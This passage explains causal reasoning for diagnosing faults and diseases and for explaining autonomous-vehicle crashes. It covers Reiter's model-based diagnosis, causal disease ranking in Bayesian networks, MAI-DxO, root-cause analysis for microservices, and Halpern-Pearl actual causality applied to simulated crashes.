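*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses other measured variables to derive narrower limits. In the fog example, knowing the weather doesn't change the overall lower limit, but it gives a separate lower limit for each condition, 90% for a late-detection crash in clear weather and the 75% already calculated for fog. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), even an incomplete causal graph can narrow the range. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu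 and Li, 2026) extends the exact limits to causes and outcomes with any number of values, such as the severity of an injury.

### Testing a causal model

A causal graph with missing arrows usually implies that some variables are independent, perhaps once others are held fixed, and engineers can check this in data. In the two-sensor graph, the sensors' misses should be independent at any given traffic density. With the heavy rain imagined above, both sensors would miss the same objects about 800 times per million in dense traffic, compared with about 480 if they had the same individual miss rates but were independent. The excess would show that the graph lacks a common cause. To count these shared misses, the engineers would need another record of which objects were there. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because different graphs can pass exactly the same tests, as the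 chain and the fork in the processor example do.

A harder test is to predict the result of an intervention that played no part in building the model. The fog model predicts that cars with a never-late detector will collide in 3.6% of encounters, while the estimate from the raw log is 2.9%. If a manufacturer fitted the detector to a random sample of cars, about 10,000 encounters would be enough to tell which was right. With realistic collision rates, it would take far more. Researchers can test their methods more easily on laboratory devices like those in *The Causal Chambers* (2024), where the causal relationships are known and a computer can set the variables.

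Experiments and logs can also be checked against each other. In the road logs, timely detection and a collision occur together in 2.5% of encounters, so the collision rate would be at least 2.5% if detection were always timely. If a track test with timely detection in every run gave a collision rate of 2%, the track would not be representative of the road.

All these tests may fail to detect a hidden confounder, so an analyst should also calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the log omits speed, and high speed doubles the risk of a collision. Suppose also that half the cars with late detection in fog are fast, compared with a quarter of those with timely detection. Late detection would then multiply the risk in fog by 3.3, not 4, and the lower limit for a foggy crash would fall from 75% to 70%. It would fall to 50% only if fast cars were more than twice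 as common among the late detections and high speed more than doubled the risk. An investigator could use speed records from even a small sample of cars to check whether that is plausible.

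## Diagnosing diseases and faults with a causal model

Diagnosing a fault or a disease means finding the causes of observed problems, such as brakes that don't grip or chest pain. A diagnostic program has to reason backwards from these findings, and usually several causes could have produced them. Engineers can often narrow the possibilities with logic because they know how a machine is supposed to work, whereas doctors mostly have to rely on probabilities.

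### Finding the broken parts

Some diagnostic programs, such as MYCIN, contain experts' rules of thumb about what usually goes wrong. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) formalised a different approach, now known as model-based diagnosis. A program of this kind starts with a description of how the system behaves when every part works. If the observed behaviour contradicts that description, the program looks for parts whose failure would remove the contradiction. It needs no record of past failures, so it can find a fault that nobody has seen before.

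Suppose a car's braking system has three parts: a pump, a front valve and a rear valve. When the computer commands braking, the front brakes grip if the pump and the front valve both work, and the rear brakes grip if the pump and the rear valve both work. One day the computer commands braking and none of the brakes grip.

The pump and the front valve can't both be working, and neither can the pump and the rear valve. Reiter calls each pair a conflict, meaning a set of parts that can't all be working given the observations. A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict and no part it could do without. This leaves two possible diagnoses, a failed pump or two failed valves.

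In Reiter's notation, SD is the description of the system, OBS is the set of observations, and AB(c) means that part c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts Δ for which

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

is consistent. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain a member of every conflict. This saves a lot of work, since a system with 30 parts has more than a billion possible combinations of faults. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it.) *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still uses essentially the same definitions.

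Logic alone doesn't indicate which diagnosis is more likely. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, also from 1987, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams added probabilities. If each part fails on one trip in 1,000, independently of the others, a broken pump is 1,000 times as likely as two broken valves. Their program could also choose the most informative measurement to make next, which here might be the pressure at the pump's outlet. However, the calculation depends on the assumption that parts fail independently. If water has got into the brake fluid and frozen, both valves may have failed together.

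A description of correct behaviour can also allow diagnoses that make no sense. Suppose that only the rear brakes fail. The single conflict is between the pump and the rear valve, so Reiter's definition allows either as the diagnosis. But the front brakes could hardly have gripped with a broken pump. The program can't rule out the pump because its description doesn't cover what happens when the pump fails. Engineers have to add the causal rule that no brake grips without pressure from the pump, which leaves only the rear valve. Reiter's framework allows such rules but doesn't require them. Without them, a diagnosis only has to be compatible with the observations, while a good explanation should also account for how those observations came about.

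NASA tested a model-based diagnostic program called Livingstone on the Deep Space One probe in May 1999. Livingstone was part of Remote Agent, software that controlled the spacecraft for short periods without instructions from the ground. Controllers simulated several faults, including a failed electronics unit, a sensor that gave false readings and a thruster stuck off. Remote Agent responded correctly by restarting the unit, ignoring the sensor and switching to a mode that didn't need the thruster. The experiment also had one real failure, a timing bug in Remote Agent's software. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware, so people on the ground had to find the bug.

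This approach suits spacecraft and brakes because their designers know how each part should behave, but nobody has such a complete description of a healthy human body.

### Networks of diseases and symptoms

Many medical programs instead use a Bayesian network with three layers. Arrows run from risk factors, such as smoking, to diseases, and from diseases to symptoms. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) uses a network of this kind with hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms. All three researchers worked at Babylon Health, a British company that offered medical advice through an app.

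The links from diseases to symptoms in their network are "noisy-OR" links. Each disease that the patient has gets one chance to cause the symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease succeeds. If disease i fails to cause the symptom with probability λᵢ, the probability that the symptom is absent is

$$P(S{=}0 \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) = \prod_i \lambda_i^{d_i}$$

where dᵢ is 1 if the patient has disease i and 0 otherwise. A symptom with ten possible causes therefore needs ten numbers, while a full table of every combination of diseases would need 1,024.

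This simplicity requires assuming that diseases act independently and that no disease prevents a symptom of another. These assumptions are usually reasonable but not always true. Diabetes, for example, can damage nerves and so hide the pain of a heart attack.

The standard way to use such a network is to rank diseases by their probability given the patient's findings. Richens and colleagues argue that this can put the wrong disease first. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it. But it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Smoking is a confounder because it makes both emphysema and heart trouble more likely.

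### Calculating what a cure would change

The two questions can have very different answers, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50% of elderly heavy smokers have emphysema and 10% have angina, independently of each other. Emphysema causes fatigue with probability 0.5 and doesn't cause chest pain. Angina causes chest pain with probability 0.8 and fatigue with probability 0.5. All other causes together produce chest pain with probability 0.1 and fatigue with probability 0.2. A patient from this group has both chest pain and fatigue.

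| Diseases present | Share of all such smokers | Probability of both symptoms | Share of those with both symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Emphysema only | 45% | 0.060 | 28.9% |
| Angina only | 5% | 0.492 | 26.3% |
| Both | 5% | 0.656 | 35.1% |

Ranking the patient's possible diseases by probability puts emphysema (64%) ahead of angina (61%), even though emphysema can't explain the chest pain.

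Richens and colleagues propose ranking diseases by expected disablement, which is the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if a doctor cured the disease. They define it as

$$E_{dis}(D, \mathcal{E}) = \sum_{S'} \left| S_+ \setminus S'_+ \right| \, P(S' \mid \mathcal{E}, do(D{=}0))$$

Here 𝓔 is the evidence about the patient, S₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has, and S′₊ is the set they would have without the disease. The sum is over every possible S′. The calculation follows the same three steps as replaying a crash, but removes the disease instead of the late detection.

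A smoker has chest pain with probability 0.82 if they have angina and 0.10 if they don't. For someone who smokes and has both angina and chest pain, the probability that curing the angina would remove the pain is therefore (0.82 − 0.10)/0.82, or 0.88. The patient has angina with probability 0.61, so the probability that curing it would remove the chest pain is 0.61 × 0.88, or 0.54.

Fatigue is more complicated because either disease can cause it. If the patient has only one of them, curing it would have a 67% chance of removing the fatigue. If the patient has both, curing one would have only a 25% chance, because the other disease or something else would often have caused fatigue anyway.

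| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the patient has it | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Probability that a cure would remove the chest pain | 0 | 0.54 |
| Probability that a cure would remove the fatigue | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Expected disablement | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Angina now ranks first by a wide margin. The doctor should still consider the emphysema, which the patient probably has and which needs treatment. Expected disablement measures what is causing the symptoms, but a doctor also wants to know what else is wrong.

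The 88% figure depends on the noisy-OR assumption that no disease prevents a symptom. Without that assumption, the model would give only a range of 88% to 100%, as it did for the late-detection crashes in fog. Expected disablement is therefore precise partly because of the choice of model.

Expected disablement also undervalues diseases whose effects overlap. If a patient has two diseases that would each have caused fatigue, curing only one leaves the fatigue, so the measure doesn't count it toward either disease. Richens and colleagues therefore define a second measure, expected sufficiency, which is the number of symptoms expected to remain if every cause except the disease were removed. It is 1.04 for angina and 0.46 for emphysema, the same order as under expected disablement. The two measures also gave almost identical results in the paper's experiments.

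### Testing causal against correlational ranking

The experiments compared these rankings with the usual ranking by probability. Both kinds of ranking used the same network, whose probabilities came from epidemiological data, medical sources and doctors, so any difference in accuracy was due to the ranking method.

The test set consisted of 1,671 vignettes, short written descriptions of imaginary patients. A separate group of doctors wrote them, and several doctors checked each one. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes, listing as many possible diseases as they thought appropriate, 2.58 on average. For each vignette, the algorithms produced a list of the same length as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the true disease was anywhere on the list.

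The doctors were correct 71.40% of the time on average. The ranking by probability was correct 72.52% of the time, the ranking by expected sufficiency 77.26%, and the ranking by expected disablement 77.22%. According to the paper's table, the causal ranking beat 32 of the 44 doctors, tied with one and lost to 11, while the ranking by probability beat 21, tied with two and lost to 21.

The causal ranking was only 2.5% more accurate when each method could name just one disease, but it missed the true disease about 30% less often when the list had more than five. The candidates below the first matter because a doctor uses them to decide which tests to order, and a serious disease that isn't on the list may go untested.

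The causal ranking placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7% of vignettes, lower in 1.9%, and at the same rank in the rest. The gain was largest for rare diseases, with the true disease placed higher in 33% of vignettes about very rare diseases but only 15% of those about very common ones. A likely reason is that a rare disease starts with a low probability, so a common disease that explains the symptoms less well can outrank it.

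This is good evidence that asking the counterfactual question helps when a causal network is already available. But the experiments didn't compare a program that has causal knowledge with one that has none. The probability ranking came from the same causal network, and the experiments included no neural network trained only on patient records.

The vignettes may also have favoured the causal ranking. A doctor writing a vignette starts with a disease and describes a patient who has it, so that disease causes most of the symptoms. Real patients often have several diseases at once, and some of their complaints are unrelated to the one that matters. Richens and colleagues sensibly avoided hospital records because the recorded diagnoses are sometimes wrong, but they overstate the result by calling it evidence from a complex real-world task. Doctors supplied both the vignettes and much of the network,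 so a mistaken belief shared by doctors could be in both, and the test would not reveal it.

On the other hand, the algorithms were at a disadvantage because the doctors could read additional notes that the network could not use. The journal's *Publisher Correction* (2020) records that the company removed some of the published source data to protect its intellectual property, so outside researchers can check only part of the study. The study also did not test whether doctors would make better decisions if they saw the causal ranking.

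### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were correct in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

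MAI-DxO doesn't appear to use an explicit causal model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, in which a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors. The paper describes no causal graph, and the probabilities are the language model's own estimates.

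Most of the accuracy comes from the language model. OpenAI's o3, with only a simple prompt, scored 78.6% in the 2025 tests. The panel of five raised this to 81.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. It also reduced the average cost of diagnostic tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Combining several panels raised the score to 85.5%. The panel helped weaker models more. A separate study in *Science*, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that the older model o1 also outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases.

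Richens and colleagues predicted that machine learning without causal reasoning would struggle to surpass human experts in certain domains. If "causal reasoning" means using an explicit causal model, MAI-DxO is strong evidence against the prediction, at least for general practitioners and hospital generalists working alone on written cases. But the language model has probably learned a lot about cause and effect from medical texts, so its success doesn't show that causal knowledge is unnecessary. These studies don't show which approach is more accurate, because the causal network's 77% and MAI-DxO's 83% come from different cases and tasks.

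MAI-DxO's results also have limits. Every patient in the difficult cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The doctors worked without specialist colleagues, whom they would normally consult about such cases. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of doctors.

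The lack of a causal model matters more for explanation. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons the patient might have come across in hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795. The record of its questions reads like a causal explanation, and a doctor can check the blood test.

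However, the panel's written discussion may not reflect what produced the diagnosis. A doctor who asked how many symptoms a given treatment would eliminate would get more generated text and have no causal model to check. With a noisy-OR network, a doctor who doubts that angina causes fatigue half the time can change that probability and see whether the ranking changes. The published results also lack the kind of validation that London would accept in place of an explanation.

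Someone also has to build the causal network before anyone can query it. Nori and colleagues point out that older Bayesian systems needed experts to supply detailed probabilities, which hindered the systems' adoption. A hospital might do better to have a language model suggest a few candidate diseases and build a small causal model of only those. This approach would need its own test, since the true disease might not be among the suggestions.

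### Tracing failures in software systems

Engineers who run large computer systems have a similar problem. A website may consist of hundreds of small programs, known as microservices, that call one another. When one slows down, those that depend on it slow down too, and dozens of alarms may go off at once. Root-cause analysis is the search for the place where the trouble started.

Suppose engineers have heated the processor in a driving computer like the one described earlier and confirmed that heat causes a backlog of camera frames, which makes detection late. Normally the processor is hot in 24% of encounters, there is a backlog in 20%, and detection is late in 14%. After a software update, the processor is still hot in 24% of encounters, but there is a backlog in 60% and detection is late in 32%.

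A program with the causal graph checks whether each variable still depends on its direct causes in the usual way. Detection is still late in 50% of encounters with a backlog and 5% of those without, so nothing is wrong with the detector. The processor is no hotter than before, but backlogs are much more common than they usually are at that temperature, so the fault must be in how the computer processes frames. Engineers can use the graph to predict that late detections will return to 14% if they fix this fault.

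A much simpler method is to blame the variable that has changed most. That also works here, because backlogs have tripled while late detections have only slightly more than doubled. Faults often have their largest effect close to where they start, and in those cases the graph doesn't help much in finding them.

Blaming the variable that changed most fails when effects grow as they spread. Suppose a database can handle 100 requests a second and receives 90. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is one divided by the spare capacity, which is 0.1 seconds. If a fault reduces the capacity to 92 requests a second, the response time rises to 0.5 seconds. An 8% loss of capacity has made responses take five times as long, so this method would blame the response time instead of the capacity. A causal method would find that the response time is what it should be for a database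 with that capacity.

Researchers test such methods by deliberately breaking part of a running system, so that they know the true cause. In a chapter of *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), Luan Pham, Huong Ha and Hongyu Zhang evaluated nine causal discovery methods and 21 root-cause methods for microservices. They found that no method did best in every situation, and they warn that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance on real systems. The same concern applies to the causal discovery methods discussed earlier.

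Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, found that simple rules matched or beat the leading published methods on four widely used benchmarks. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and built a harder one with 1,430 failures. On it, the best of 11 published methods ranked the true cause first in only 37% of cases, and the average was 21%. Some researchers now try to do without a graph, as in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026).

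These results are a reason to try the simple method first, and to doubt any causal method whose developers haven't compared it with a simple one. A wrong causal graph can also be worse than none, because it sends engineers to the wrong part of the system. But a list of the largest changes only shows engineers where to look. To decide whether to withdraw the software update from every car, they also need a causal model to work out how many late detections that would prevent.

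## Finding the causes of one failure of an autonomous system

Investigators explaining a single crash usually start with the but-for test. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. In the first foggy crash described earlier, late detection passes the test because the car would have stopped 20 metres short of the truck with timely detection.

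The test gives the wrong answer when more than one thing was enough on its own to cause the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a car detects a truck too late to stop, and its brakes have also failed. Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the crash, because the other would still have caused it. The test therefore implies that neither fault caused the crash.

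The test also goes wrong in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

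In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause that handles both problems. They revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample, and Halpern made it simpler and stricter in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

The 2015 version needs a structural causal model M and a context u, which is the set of values that the background variables had in the case under investigation. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

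1. X had the values x, and φ happened.
2. There is some other setting x′ of X, and some set W of variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept the value w that it actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it is

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

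If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. Unlike the but-for test, the definition also lets an investigator hold some facts about what really happened fixed while changing the supposed cause. The third condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

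Halpern applies the definition to the bottle using variables for the two throws and for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. In fact, Billy's rock did not hit. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it leaves the bottle broken whatever other facts the investigator holds fixed.

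In the overdetermined crash, changing only the detection or only the brakes would not have prevented the crash, even with other facts held fixed. Changing both would have prevented it. The actual cause is therefore late detection and brake failure together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. An engineer can conclude from this that one repair would not have been enough. The 2001 and 2005 versions would call each fault a cause in its own right, because they let the investigator imagine that the other fault was absent.

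These answers depend on the choice of variables. If the model of the bottle had no variables for the hits, it would have the same structure as the overdetermined crash, and Suzy and Billy would have the same causal status. Halpern also shows that part of a cause can become a full cause if the model includes variables for the mechanism, such as whether a forest fire started from a match, from lightning or from both.

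The definition sometimes gives answers that a court might not want. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the companies are a cause only together. If it takes 80, A is the only cause, although Halpern notes that a court would typically want to hold B partly responsible.

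The definition's result in another of Halpern's examples is harder to accept. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin, who would otherwise have done nothing, then adds poison, and the man survives. The definition makes the antidote a cause of his survival, because with the poison held fixed he would have died without it. By the same reasoning, an emergency brake that makes a driver inattentive and then prevents the resulting crash would be a cause of the driver's safety. Halpern's remedy is to ignore comparisons with situations that are less normal than what happened, but someone then has to decide what is normal.

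Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) adds that the definition leaves out relevance and contrast, which both matter to people who want an explanation. For example, someone who asks why a car hit a truck may want to know why it didn't swerve.

### How hard it is to compute

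To check a suspected cause, an investigator may have to try holding many sets of facts fixed, and each extra variable doubles the number of possible sets. Halpern proves that checking a cause with a single variable is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large model. Checking a cause with several variables is D^P-complete, which is at least as hard, because the investigator must also show that no smaller set of those variables would suffice. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) shows that checking a cause under the 2005 version of the definition belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

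These results are about the worst case. *Actual Causality Canvas* (Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, 2020) reports that its software answers causal queries in less than six seconds on models with 8,000 variables.

For some kinds of model, checking a cause is easy even in the worst case. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the definition to fault trees. Engineers usually use these trees to find out what can go wrong, whereas an investigator wants to know why something has gone wrong. In an ordinary fault tree, an extra fault never repairs the system, so the investigator only has to check that the failure disappears when the suspected faults are removed and returns if any one of them is put back. With the 2015 definition, this check takes time polynomial in the size of the tree.

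In the braking system from the previous section, none of the brakes grip if the pump fails or if both valves fail. Suppose investigators find that the pump and the front valve had failed but the rear valve still worked. The pump is the only actual cause, because with a working pump the rear brakes would have gripped. Under the 2001 definition, the front valve is also a cause if the tree connects the three parts directly to the loss of braking, but not if it has a separate event for "both valves failed". Caltais and colleagues see this dependence on the tree's structure as an advantage, since engineers can intervene on an intermediate event. For an accident investigation it seems a drawback, because two engineers who agree on every fact could reach different answers by drawing the tree differently.

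### Which obstacles were enough to cause the crash

Nobody has a fault tree for a neural network that steers a car. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) do without one by treating the controller as a black box that they can run in a simulator. (A cyber-physical system is a machine controlled by software.) Their simulated car drives along a track with circular obstacles. A neural network controls its steering and acceleration using images from lidar, a laser sensor. The car sometimes hits an obstacle, and the aim is to explain why.

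The causal model has one on/off variable for each obstacle and one for the outcome, which is 1 if the original crash happens again. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the others are removed:

$$(M, u_0) \models [V_{suf} \leftarrow 1]\,(O = 1)$$

Here u₀ is the empty track, and the formula means that putting the obstacles in V_suf back on it recreates the outcome. Researchers had already used this kind of model to explain image classifiers, but Elimelech and colleagues argue that without three corrections it gives wrong explanations for moving systems.

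They hold the track fixed. Changing its shape or width would also move the obstacles, whose positions are defined relative to it, and might cause a different kind of crash, which would not explain the original one.

They also count only obstacles that the car observed. If the car crashes early, the obstacles further along can't have influenced it, but a search without this restriction might still include one in an explanation. The unobserved obstacles stay on the track during the test runs, so if some observed obstacles are removed, the car may drive further than it originally did and hit an unobserved one.

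Finally, they require the same type of crash, which means that the car hits the same obstacle. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because almost any change to the obstacles alters the path slightly.

The simplest algorithm tries every subset of the observed obstacles and returns the smallest one that reproduces the crash. With 6 observed obstacles that takes 64 simulation runs, but with 15 it would take 32,768.

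Their faster algorithm first estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility, a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. An obstacle's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or zero if none does. An obstacle whose removal alone changes the outcome has a responsibility of 1, and one that has to be removed together with one other has a responsibility of 1/2.

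To estimate these values, the algorithm removes random sets of obstacles and records which removals change the outcome. It then starts again without the observed obstacles and adds them back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs. The resulting set is usually too large, so an optional last step tries all its subsets.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. This table gives the median number of simulation runs, with the last step included:

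| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With 15 obstacles, the guided search with 200 samples took about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search, and the median explanation had three obstacles with both. Without the last step, the guided search took only 207 runs, but the median explanation had 7.5 obstacles. With 100 samples, the estimates of responsibility were worse, so the search had to add more obstacles before the crash recurred, and the last step had many more subsets to try.

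The guided search isn't worth using on simple scenes. With 6 or 9 obstacles, 200 samples take more runs than the whole exhaustive search. The median of 1,152 runs is also less reliable than it looks. The exhaustive search runs once for each subset of the observed obstacles, so its total for any crash is a power of two. With eight crashes, a median of 1,152 can only be the midpoint between 256 and 2,048. In the crash that took 256 runs, the car had observed only 8 of the 15 obstacles, and a guided search that starts with 200 samples could hardly have saved any runs. The larger savings come from crashes in which the car observed more obstacles. Estimating how large those savings typically are would require a test on more than eight crashes.

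### What would have prevented it

A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a failure, which is valuable when failures are rare. They can keep the obstacles in the explanation, vary everything else, and generate more crashes of the same kind to study. But it does not tell them how to prevent the crash, because some other set of obstacles may have been sufficient too. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore search for necessary explanations directly:

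$$(M, u_1) \models [V_{nec} \leftarrow 0]\,(O = 0)$$

This time u₁ is the original scene, and the formula means that removing the obstacles in V_nec changes the outcome. A necessary explanation is also an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, since the model has no variables between the obstacles and the outcome to hold fixed.

In one of their scenes, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles would not cause the crash on their own. This is overdetermination again. Obstacles 1 and 3 correspond to the late detection and the failed brakes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but that explains little, because obstacle 6 is the one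 the car hit.

Engineers have to run the simulation to find out what removing obstacles does, because an extra obstacle can push a car onto a safer path. If extra obstacles could never prevent a crash, engineers could work out the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones. Each necessary explanation would have to include at least one obstacle from every sufficient one, much as Reiter's diagnoses include a part from every conflict.

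The algorithm for necessary explanations resembles the earlier one. It estimates each obstacle's responsibility from 50 random removals, removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and then looks for a smaller set whose removal also changes the outcome. Yaacov and colleagues tested it on 1,200 crashes in LiteRacer, the simple simulator from the earlier study, and 300 in MetaDrive, a more realistic one. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed, and the algorithm wasn't allowed to remove the one the car hit.

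They compared the guided search with a simple search that tries small sets first and stops at the first success. The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The reduction ranged from 22% to 78% in LiteRacer and from 5% to 28% in MetaDrive. It was smallest on a curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, where the guided search took 324 runs instead of 340. The guided search saves few runs when a small set is enough to change the outcome, because the simple search finds that set quickly.

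By this definition, a removal also changes the outcome if it makes the car hit a different obstacle. An engineer who wants to prevent crashes therefore has to check that the car finishes the track safely.

### Comparison with DeCaF and random search

Engineers can also look for a safe version of a failed test without first identifying the causes of the failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes how DeCaF does this for models of control systems. One of its test systems is an automatic transmission whose engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In a failed test, the throttle and brake signals push the engine past that limit. DeCaF finds a similar pair of signals that keeps the engine below the limit and infers a rule for passing, such as keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven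 seconds.

DeCaF trains a model on passed and failed tests and uses it to look for promising changes. Ghazal and colleagues call this a causal model, but they also write that it "captures correlations" between inputs and results. The final answer is causal because DeCaF runs every proposed change in the simulator. On three simulated systems, its best variant found a working change for 82% of failed tests on average, while random search found one for 46% or 55%, depending on the trained model.

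Yaacov and colleagues compared three methods for avoiding a crash by moving obstacles as little as possible, with 400 simulation runs each. Their method used a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. The other two were DeCaF's best variant and a random search that could move any obstacle.

The task was evidently easy in LiteRacer, where their method and random search both succeeded every time, though DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder, and their method had the highest success rate in every setting. The gap was also large with fewer runs. With only 100 runs on a straight MetaDrive road with 18 obstacles, their method succeeded in 15 of 20 crashes (75%), random search in 9 (45%) and DeCaF in 3 (15%). The other settings also had only 20 crashes each.

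When all three methods succeeded with 400 runs, the necessary explanations led to the smallest changes in 74 of the 75 settings. For example, on one narrow LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. The method typically took 7 to 20 minutes for 400 runs, which was about as long as random search and faster than DeCaF. This is fast enough for an investigator but much too slow for a driver who needs an explanation while driving.

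This is good evidence that identifying the causes first makes the search more efficient, but the comparison put DeCaF at a disadvantage. For some of the systems in the original study, DeCaF could use up to 15,000 simulation runs per requirement to build its training data, while here it had at most 400. It was also designed for signals that change over time, not for stationary obstacles.

### What the obstacle model leaves out

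For the foggy crash, these explanations would leave out fog and late detection, which the manufacturer wants to know about. Fog affects the whole scene, so Elimelech and colleagues' rules would hold it fixed along with the track. The search would find only that the truck was sufficient for the crash.

Late detection is also missing because the model has a single layer of inputs that lead straight to the outcome, with no variables in between for what the car detected, when it detected it or how hard it braked. Without variables like these, the model can't represent most cases of preemption. Requiring the same type of crash partly makes up for this. If the car would have hit obstacle 7 had obstacle 6 not been there, removing obstacle 6 still counts as changing the outcome. Elimelech and colleagues plan to add more layers, which would make the search require much more computation.

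The obstacles also don't move, even when one is removed. In real traffic, the cars behind a removed car would speed up. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned traffic simulator in which other road users react when the program changes what one of them does. But the program turns safe scenes into dangerous ones for testing, and it uses a formula based on speed, distance and timing to choose which road user to change. Nobody has yet combined such a simulator with the search for actual causes used in these studies. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends the definition and the degree of responsibility to inputs that vary continuously instead of being on or off.

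Both obstacle studies assume that the same scene always leads to the same drive. But real sensors are noisy, and small differences in timing can change what a controller does. Suppose removing an obstacle reduced the probability of a crash from 90% to 40%. A single run without the obstacle could end either way, so the investigator would need many runs for each set of obstacles and a rule for how much the crash rate must change for an obstacle to count as a cause.

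An explanation of a real crash would also be only as good as the simulation of it. Engineers would have to rebuild the scene and make the simulated car crash in the same way. Even then, the simulated car might be reacting to something the real car's sensors never picked up.

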